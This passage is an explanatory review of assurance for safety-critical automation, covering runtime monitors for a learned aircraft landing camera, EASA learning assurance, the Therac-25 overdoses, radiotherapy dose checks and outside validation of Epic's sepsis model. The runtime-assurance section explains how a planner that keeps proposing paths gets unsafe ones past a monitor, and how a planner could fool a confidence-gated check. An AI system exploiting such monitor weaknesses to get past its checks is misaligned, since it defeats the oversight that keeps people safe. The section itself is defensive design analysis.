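The hardest number to justify is p_B, the assessor's remaining doubt after all the proofs and reviews, which no feasible amount of testing can measure directly. A geofence monitor might be simple enough for a low value to be credible. Any value much below one would be hard to defend for a monitor that finds runways with a neural network.

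### Three monitors for a landing camera

Developers have nevertheless built monitors to judge whether a landing camera's network is right. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the same task. They trained a small object-detection network to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways made with Google Earth, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, detected one that was not there, or drew a box that did not match the true one closely enough. By this fairly strict measure, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

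Each monitor used different information:

- The operating-conditions monitor used position and attitude data from other instruments to check that the aircraft was within the range of approaches that the system was designed for.
- The input monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images.
- The model monitor read values from inside the network, just before its output, and checked whether they resembled those that had accompanied correct detections in training.

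The table gives the results as shares of all test images, except in the last column, which follows from the other figures.

| Monitor | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

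Together, the three monitors roughly halved the number of wrong results that the system accepted, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have left accepted wrong results on about 12% of all images, which is not much worse. Among the results that passed all three monitors, 18% were still wrong, compared with 20% without the monitors. Many of the correct results that the operating-conditions monitor rejected came from approaches that the system was never meant to handle, so those rejections should count less against it.

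Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise and extra brightness to the test images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, so no wrong result got through. The model monitor had been the most selective of the three on ordinary images, but it let through wrong results on 76.9% of these. Dario and colleagues explain that the model monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

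The input monitor also had weaknesses. It rejected nearly every image with even slight noise, although the network still handled about two-thirds of them correctly. With one moderate form of blur, it only reduced wrong results from 38.6% of images to 32.7%.

Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good results for use in a safety-critical system. The experiment used a small network and simple monitors, and it evaluated each image separately. A real landing system would receive many images a second and could ignore an isolated error. Ignoring isolated errors would help less in fog, which affects every image on the approach.

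### What happens when a planner can try again

A monitor can also perform much worse in service than in testing if the learned component can keep making new proposals. Suppose a learned planner proposes approach paths, and the monitor wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. Whenever the monitor rejects a path, the planner proposes another, and the aircraft flies the first one that passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analysed a case in which every proposal is unsafe and the monitor's errors on different proposals are independent. The probability that it admits at least one of k proposals is then

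1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The planner does not have to be trying to fool the monitor. Many AI systems routinely generate several candidates and use one that passes a check.

Independent errors help when programs vote, but here they increase the risk, because each proposal gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If the monitor made the same judgement about every proposal, the risk would stay at 5% however many it checked. If engineers know nothing about how the errors are related, they can only say that the risk is at most 5% times the number of proposals, which reaches 100% at 20 proposals.

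Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor certify a whole set of safe actions, using only its own information, and let the planner choose from that set. The monitor then has to limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. If that chance is 5% for a given decision, it stays at 5% however many attempts the planner makes, because the set does not change between attempts. The risk still accumulates across decisions.

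To calculate the set, the monitor estimates a region that should contain the aircraft's true state, such as its position and speed. It then permits only actions that would be safe from every point in the region. If this calculation involves no randomness, the probability of a safety violation during the flight is at most Γ + η. Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated region, and η is the remaining doubt about the engineers' proof that the permitted actions and the fallback keep the aircraft safe.

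The bound holds for any planner, including a hostile one, as long as the planner can reach the controls only through the monitor. Some shortcuts would break this condition without looking like a bypass. For instance, if the monitor skipped its check whenever the planner reported high confidence, a bad planner could get anything through by always reporting high confidence.

This would let developers replace the planner without a new safety argument, which is the main attraction of Simplex. But the safety case now depends heavily on the estimate of the aircraft's state. If the landing camera's network supplies that estimate, the network is part of the safety case again, and retraining it would require a new argument. A poor estimate also makes the region larger and leaves fewer actions that are safe from every point in it, so the aircraft would go around more often. The paper contains proofs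 and no experiments, so it does not show how often that would happen.

### When the monitor cannot tell two situations apart

Sometimes the sensors do not provide enough information for any monitor to make the right decision. Suppose that in haze the available data look almost the same whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway or with a parallel taxiway. Continuing the descent is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. Wan and colleagues proved that

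α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In this example, α is the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe action when the aircraft is lined up with the taxiway, and β is the probability that it forbids the descent when the aircraft is lined up with the runway. The third term, δ, measures how different the data are in the two cases, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap.

If δ is 0 and the airline wants the monitor to permit 99% of good approaches, β is 0.01, so α must be at least 0.99 and the monitor would permit almost every descent towards the taxiway. If δ is 0.5, α must still be at least 0.49. Neither better software nor a second monitor that uses the same data can lower these minimums.

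The aircraft can still be safe if it takes an action acceptable in both cases, such as a go-around. The operator could also ban the system from airports where the confusion can arise. But to land in these conditions, the system needs different information, perhaps from a radio beacon beside the runway or a sensor that works through haze.

### Assuring the model itself

These difficulties are the main argument for the trustworthiness approach. Conventional monitors cannot judge most of what matters in an image, and the learned ones tested so far reject too many good results. Each unnecessary go-around burns fuel and adds work for pilots and controllers. If the network made fewer errors, a cautious monitor would be easier to tolerate.

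Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can yet assure a network well enough to rely on it. Conventional assurance requires a statement of what the component must do, how accurately, and what could go wrong, followed by evidence that the finished component meets these requirements. Learned perception systems usually lack most of this. Many researchers instead try to show that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its answer. In 2024 the methods for guaranteeing this worked only on relatively simple systems. A robust network can still be wrong, because it may give the same incorrect answer to every slightly altered version of an image.

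EASA, the European regulator, has been working out what assurance of a learned component should include. Between 2019 and 2021 it ran two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft, and landing guidance was the example in the first. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the resulting method, which EASA calls learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W:

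1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those for the whole system.
2. They collect and label separate sets of data for training, for comparing candidate models, and for the final test.
3. They choose the performance measures and the types of model to try, then train models until they find the best one.
4. They evaluate that model on the test data and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
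5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as well there.
6. They carry out an independent verification of the data and the learning, to confirm that the data met the requirements and that the developers used it correctly.
7. They verify that the component meets the requirements that they started with.

If developers evaluate many models on the same test data and keep the best, the data gradually becomes part of the development process. It then provides less independent evidence, and the final score may be too high. How developers divide the data also matters. Dario and colleagues kept all the images of any one runway in the same set, because the images were so similar that a random division would have let them test the network on runways it had already learned.

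They also found that only 64% of the images in the original training set fell within the conditions they had specified for the system. Independent verification of the data should catch this kind of mismatch, which an accuracy score might not reveal. But it cannot show that the requirements cover every important condition. If nobody thought of wet runways at sunset, the training data, the test data and the verification could all omit them.

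### EASA's proposed rules

EASA is now turning this work into regulation, and published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

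EASA grades AI systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 landing system might show the pilot where the runway is, while a Level 2 system might fly the approach under the pilot's supervision. A Level 3 system could land the aircraft with little or no human involvement. EASA's 2025 proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation website, lists further exclusions, including systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service. If that summary is accurate, the proposal might cover a camera that advises pilots in clear weather, but probably not one that an aircraft relies on to land in fog.

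In June, EASA (2026) went further with Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. The new issue covers Level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. A concept paper is guidance, not law. In the previous issue, from 2024, EASA used visual landing guidance as a worked example but described the paper's objectives as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

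Developers also have no regulatory guidelines for choosing tools and methods to meet the objectives, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Two companies could therefore both claim to have verified that their data was representative after doing very different amounts of work.

### Tools whose output someone checks

Aviation companies also use AI tools on the ground, for example to find patterns in maintenance records. Regulators may require a company to qualify such a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its task. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, the company should qualify the tool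 to a level that matches the risk.

This applies the dependability approach to tools. It resembles checking a mathematical proof by machine, but most work in aviation has no equally reliable checker, so much depends on what regulators accept as full and independent verification.

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to draw a box around the runway in each of 100,000 training images. If staff inspect only 1,000 of them, they learn roughly how often the tool makes mistakes but leave the other 99,000 unchecked. If they inspect all 100,000 with the tool's box already on the screen, they may accept boxes they would have drawn differently. They could make the check more independent by marking each runway before seeing the tool's answer, but that would require most of the work the tool was meant to save.

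## Radiotherapy from the Therac-25 to independent dose checks

Radiotherapy machines have long used hardware interlocks, which are circuits or mechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the machine's settings are safe. These are much simpler than the monitors for landing cameras. In the early 1980s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling the Therac-25, in which the software that controlled the beam also took over much of the interlocks' work. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

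### One program for the beam and its checks

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For tumours near the skin, it produced a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired about 100 times as much current at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable rotated the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

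*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs AECL's safeguards from lawsuits and regulators' files. The company's previous machine, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but AECL and a French partner had added it to a design that already worked without one. Separate circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented unsafe settings. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25. The same computer moved the turntable and checked its position by reading three small switches. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing routines from earlier machines.

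In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining errors out of the analysis. The two figures therefore seem to cover only faulty components and random disturbances, such as a particle changing a stored bit. No feasible amount of testing could have supported probabilities this low for software errors.

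### How quick typing caused an overdose

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, noticed, and changed it to "e". Her correction exposed a fault in how different parts of the program shared information:

1. When she first reached the end of the form, the data-entry routine treated the prescription as complete and set the beam for X-rays.
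2. The routine then began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the magnets were ready.
4. Another routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The data-entry routine did not read the entry again, so the beam kept its X-ray setting.
5. No part of the program compared the two settings. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

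The prescribed dose was 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the man received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one requested, because the beam was too intense for the chambers that measured it. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed a key to continue and the beam came on again. The man died five months later. The fault that caused the overdose also kept the chambers from revealing it, which made this a common-cause failure.

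AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the message. One of them reportedly told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the error at will. Leveson and Turner explain that Hager and the operator had to edit the prescription as quickly as someone who did it every day. Testers who typed slowly would not have found the fault, however long they ran the machine.

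The accident in January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each pass through a set-up routine, and it made several hundred passes while preparing a treatment. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. The turntable was still in the position where a lamp is used to align the patient, and the beam came on at full energy.

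### The fault that only blew fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, investigated whether the older Therac-20 had the same software fault. His centre used one for teaching, and whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times in a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the fault. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

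The Therac-20's good safety record was therefore evidence about its software and interlocks together. AECL reused some of the software in the Therac-25 without all the interlocks, so the record no longer applied. AECL might have taken the blown fuses as a warning, but nobody connected them with the software until after the Tyler accidents.

AECL was also too confident in its repairs. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed one of the turntable's position switches, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed how the computer read the switches and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns that December, more than a year before the accident with the counter, the staff examined her heating pad as a possible cause. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because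 of AECL's figure, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

In September 1985 an independent consultant recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position. Canada's regulator asked AECL to install one that November, but AECL did not do so at the time. An interlock with its own sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 accident in Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the operator's final entry but the beam settings had not changed to match.

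After the 1987 accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian authorities told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatments. AECL's final repair plan included the sensor, hardware interlocks and a circuit that would halt the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The circuit could respond to the radiation itself, so it did not depend on finding every remaining software error. Ed Miller of the FDA admitted that such errors might remain but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophes.

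In a second safety analysis, AECL assigned software errors a generic rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. Leveson and Turner doubted that one figure could fit every kind of error. But AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code. After the inspection left little confidence in two functions, AECL added interlocks for both that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner considered this response suitably cautious. Such interlocks have not become universal, and Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

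### A second program recalculates the dose

An interlock can stop a dangerous beam, but it cannot check whether a treatment plan gives a particular patient the right dose. Hospital staff prepare the plan with a planning system, a program that calculates the dose throughout the body. The program uses a CT scan, outlines of the tumour and nearby organs (contours), and a model of the hospital's beam. If the calculation is wrong, the machine will deliver the wrong dose even if it is working correctly.

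Hospitals therefore recalculate the dose with a second program. Two task groups of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) have written guidance on this. Task Group 114 covered conformal treatments, in which the beam's shape follows the outline of the tumour. Task Group 219 covered intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which the beam's strength also varies from place to place. *Independent Dose and MU Verification for IMRT Patient Specific Quality Assurance* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, 2021) sets out Task Group 219's recommendations. The group wants a second calculation for every IMRT plan, according to a summary in *What is a Medical Physicist?*, an article by the software company Radformation. The second program's "algorithms and/or beam data" should be independent of the planning system, so a hospital can apparently comply even if the two programs share one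 of these.

A simple example with invented figures shows how the check works. A plan calls for 200 rads at the centre of a tumour from a single beam of 250 monitor units, the units in which the machine measures its output. Under reference conditions, one monitor unit delivers one rad. Each program multiplies the monitor units by one factor for the size of the beam and another for the depth of the tumour:

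- Planning system: 250 × 1.05 × 0.76 = 199.5 rads
- Second program: 250 × 0.98 × 0.76 = 186.2 rads

The second result is 6.7% lower. This difference exceeds 5%, the most common limit for IMRT in a 2012 survey of medical physicists, so the physicist holds the plan and looks for the cause. The second program might be at fault, since simple algorithms work poorly near lungs and air cavities. But the physicist checks the hospital's original beam measurements and finds that someone typed 1.05 into the planning system instead of 0.98. The corrected plan needs about 269 monitor units. The physicist must also find out which earlier patients' plans used the wrong factor.

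But if the hospital had measured the factor wrongly and entered 1.05 in both programs, both would have calculated 199.5 rads and the plan would have passed. The patient would have received 186.2 rads. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* warns of this problem, because the two programs generally need the same measured data.

More than half of the survey's respondents used the second calculation to check the dose at a single point, and only 6% calculated it in three dimensions. About 31% did not use second-calculation software for treatments in which the machine rotates around the patient. These results come from the Task Group 219 report, whose opening also appears in *Electronic charting of radiation therapy planning and treatment* (Mechalakos, Dieterich and colleagues, 2021). Three-dimensional checks have become more common since 2012.

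### What the two calculations still share

Even when the second program has its own algorithm and beam data, it normally uses the same scan and contours as the first. If staff load another patient's scan, both programs can correctly calculate the dose for the wrong patient's anatomy.

Hospitals also measure many plans before treatment by delivering them to a detector, often inside a block of plastic. This tests the machine as well as the calculation, but it leaves the patient out. *Independent calculation of dose from a helical TomoTherapy unit* lists errors that it cannot reveal, including the wrong patient scan and a wrong table for converting the scan into tissue densities. The different checks can, in principle, find different errors:

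| Error | Hospital's measurement | Second calculation | Outside test with a mailed phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam data in the planning system only | Yes, if large | Yes, with its own data | Yes |
| Wrong beam measurement in both programs | Yes, if large | No | Yes |
| Machine delivers a correct plan badly | Yes | No | If the fault is present that day |
| Wrong density table | No | If it has its own table | Perhaps |
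| Contour misses part of a tumour | No | No | No |

According to *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, the main drawbacks of measurement are uncertainty in how staff set it up and the time it takes on the treatment machine.

### What mailed phantoms found

A mailed phantom is a test object with radiation detectors inside. An outside laboratory sends it to a hospital, which scans it, plans a treatment and irradiates it like a patient. The laboratory then reads the detectors itself, so its result does not depend on the hospital's instruments. The Houston branch of the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) uses mailed phantoms to check hospitals that want to take part in clinical trials.

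Between 2001 and 2011, under an earlier name, it sent head and neck phantoms to 763 institutions. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 929 of the 1,139 irradiations, or 82%, met its criteria, which allowed errors of up to 7% in the dose or 4 millimetres in its position. With a dose limit of 5%, only 69% would have passed. The pass rate rose from about 69% at the start to 91%, but part of the rise may reflect practice with the test, because some hospitals irradiated the phantom again to improve on a poor result. The 210 failures occurred even though the hospitals knew an outsider would measure the dose.

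Stephen Kry, a physicist who worked on the programme, examined whether the hospitals' own checks had given any warning. For each of 337 phantom irradiations, 18 of which had failed, his team looked up the hospital's measurement of the plan and recalculated the dose independently. Kry's *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, presented in 2018, reported a sensitivity of 6% for the measurements, or one of the 18 failures, and 72% for recalculation, or 13 of the 18.

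A pass on the hospital's own measurement was therefore almost no evidence that the plan was good. Before any check, 5.3% of the irradiations were unacceptable. Assuming no false alarms, 5.1% of those that passed the measurement were unacceptable, compared with 1.5% for recalculation. False alarms would make both figures slightly higher.

Hospitals might have done better with stricter limits, so Kry also compared the methods across all possible limits. The usual score is the probability that a method ranks a random bad plan as worse than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Measurement scored 0.60 and recalculation 0.79, a much smaller difference than the twelvefold one in sensitivity. Neither method worked well for modest errors, according to the 2019 paper *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement*.

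The kind of error partly explains the result. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites a finding that calculation errors affected 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones. IROC had developed its recalculation system to find such errors, as *Treatment planning system calculation errors are present in most* (2017) describes. If more of the failures had come from machines that delivered correctly calculated plans inaccurately, recalculation would have found fewer of them.

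Measurements should also find calculation errors, but the usual comparison can miss them. *Impact of the MLC leaf‐tip model in a commercial TPS* describes 27 deliberately inaccurate beam models, which differed in how they represented the tips of the metal leaves that shape the beam. Models with the tips misplaced by up to about a millimetre looked very similar in routine checks, although measurements with the mailed phantom could distinguish them. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* found that the standard comparison of dose across a plane detected hardly any plan errors, while measuring the dose at one point was more sensitive. About 2.3% of plans failed, and the review warns that if no plan ever fails at a hospital, its test may be insensitive. According to *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation*, traditional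 measurements may not be sensitive enough to detect many kinds of failure, including errors in transferring the plan, delivering the beam and calculating the dose.

Manufacturers of measuring equipment dispute Kry's conclusions. Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) lists the superiority of recalculation among its "misconceptions". Sun Nuclear has an obvious commercial interest, but there are other reasons for caution. Eighteen failures are too few to estimate the sensitivity of either method precisely. Kry's recalculation was also more independent than many hospitals' would be, because IROC used generic beam models for each class of machine rather than the hospital's own data. A hospital that feeds its own measurements into both programs should expect to catch fewer errors. Kry was also a member of Task Group 219, which still advises physicists not to rely on recalculation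 alone.

### Learned models that check learned contours

Learned models now draw many contours and help design plans. The second calculation can check the dose in a plan whether a person or a learned model designed it, because the physics is the same. No equivalent calculation can check a contour. Experts often disagree about where a tumour or organ ends, and learned models are especially prone to error where the scan has low contrast.

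Staff therefore review the model's contours slice by slice. *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, a review from September 2026, reports that this check still relies heavily on physicians and dosimetrists, the specialists who prepare plans. They usually start with the model's outline on the screen, which may influence their judgement.

Researchers often score a contour with the Dice coefficient, which compares the volume A inside the model's outline with the volume B inside an expert's:

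Dice = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (A + B).

The Dice coefficient is 1 for a perfect match. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, a 2026 study of rectal cancer, reported that, for the region to be treated, the first version of a model scored 0.88 and an updated version scored 0.93. If the model's outline and the expert's each enclose 100 cubic centimetres, a score of 0.93 means that the model missed 7 of the expert's 100. The score is the same wherever those 7 cubic centimetres are, but the effect on treatment can differ. A thin layer missing all the way round might do little harm, because plans include a safety margin, while a single piece missing at one end of the tumour may get too little radiation.

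A checker therefore has to consider how an error would affect the dose. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* (2025) uses predicted doses to help staff review automated contours of organs in the brain. A small error in an organ far from the beam may not need correcting, while one beside the tumour could change the plan.

Automatic checking is most attractive in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff adjust the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table, so they have little time to review it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (2026) describes a learned checker for this setting that estimates its own uncertainty. Staff could then concentrate on the contours for which that uncertainty is high. However, a model can make a mistake with low estimated uncertainty, especially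 if it learned the mistake from its training data.

A checker can judge a contour on its own or compare it with one from another source, such as a second model. Comparison can catch an error only when the two contours differ, and two models can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Shared training data is an obvious cause. If both models learned from doctors who habitually left out the top of an organ, both will leave it out and their contours will agree closely. The expert contours used for testing may also omit it, and then the accuracy scores will not reveal the error either.

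Evidence that a checker works is harder to keep current when the contouring software is updated. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (2025) notes that hospitals lack acceptance criteria for these products, while developers keep retraining them on more varied data. A hospital that tested its checker against last year's contouring model does not know how well the checker detects the new version's errors. Retraining the checker and the contouring model on the same additional patients could also make their mistakes more alike.

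Tests on unusual patients can expose such weaknesses sooner than tests on typical ones. Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, chose 69 cases that included pacemakers, artificial hips and a collapsed lung. A hospital could run both its contouring model and its checker on a similar set, have doctors draw the contours without seeing either result, and count how often the checker accepts a wrong contour. It would need more than 69 cases to be confident, because even if the checker accepted no wrong contours in that many, the true rate could be about 4%.

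## The Epic sepsis model and validation by outsiders

Doctors can test a contouring model by outlining the same organs without seeing its output. A model that predicts sepsis is harder to test, because hospital records show who had sepsis largely through what doctors did about it.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise in its first hours. More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine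 patients*.

### The score and what Epic reported

The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record. It produced a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score at which the software would alert staff. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

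Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. As Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains, Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. It set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

Epic's own documents and studies with its customers put the model's area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, which Kry also used to compare dose checks, is here the probability that a random patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC covers every alert threshold, so a hospital cannot improve it by changing when the alert goes off. It also does not depend on how common sepsis is, so a model with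 a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when sepsis is rare.

### The first outside test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. The validation was external because the patients came from Michigan Medicine, which was not one of the three sites that supplied Epic's training data. The researchers had also not helped to build the model.

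The study covered about 38,500 hospital stays by more than 27,000 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A billing code for sepsis counted only if the patient also showed signs of organ failure. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 7% of stays.

The model's AUC was 0.63. At Michigan's threshold, it flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, about 70 would have sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them, miss 47, and flag about 158 patients without sepsis, so only one in eight flagged patients would have it. If staff reassessed patients at every alert, they would have to assess 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

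The model could still be valuable if doctors had missed the few patients it found. The Michigan team therefore checked which patients had received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 patients who had not. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that, in real use, the model would probably have identified these 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

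According to the published counts, roughly 870 patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 21% of them, compared with about 39% of the patients with sepsis who did get antibiotics in time. A second check is most useful on the cases that the first one misses, but the model was only about half as likely to flag those cases as the others.

Epic also objected that Michigan's threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught even fewer cases, and the AUC would have stayed the same. Epic responded to the complaint that the model was secret by saying that its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures.

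Epic and Michigan got different results partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called a definition based only on billing codes imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

A more serious problem was that Epic timed the onset of sepsis from when clinicians acted. A model trained on that time learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, and, as Singh pointed out, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis".

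The inputs had a similar flaw because they included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the order raises the patient's score from 4 to 7, and the alert goes off. At 11:30 a laboratory result shows organ damage, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation would count the alert as 75 minutes' warning, although the doctor had acted before it. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict.

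Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's accuracy depended on such late scores. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, and took each patient's highest score up to three different moments:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
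| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until a clinician ordered a test or treatment for sepsis, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing when judged only on scores from before clinicians acted. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians acted before the patient met the definition of sepsis. An evaluation that counts scores up to the time the patient met the definition therefore includes many that came too late to give clinicians new information.

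Part of the drop also occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On a rough reading, the shortage of early data explains more than half of the Epic model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47, and leakage may explain the rest.

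Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model could benefit patients even if it adds no new information. An alert might remind a busy team to give antibiotics that a doctor has already ordered, but a simple timer could do the same.

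### What validation data must be independent of

The Michigan researchers were organisationally independent of Epic, but the model's inputs, its training labels and some of the test evidence all depended on the same source, clinicians' judgement.

AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for learned components, addresses part of this problem. Like EASA's learning assurance, it requires separate data for training, comparing versions and the final check. The last set, which AMLAS calls verification data, must stay hidden from the developers until the model is finished.

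AMLAS also calls for more independence between development and verification as the component becomes more critical. How critical a sepsis score is depends on how a hospital uses it. If the score only adds patients to a nurse's review list and ordinary screening continues, a patient the model misses is about as well off as they would have been without it. A test by the hospital's own analysts on hidden data may then be enough. If staff stop screening patients with low scores, a missed case could delay treatment, and people with no stake in the model should run the test.

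Hidden data from the developers' own hospitals would not show how the model performs elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version, covering nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, which found that its performance varied between hospitals.

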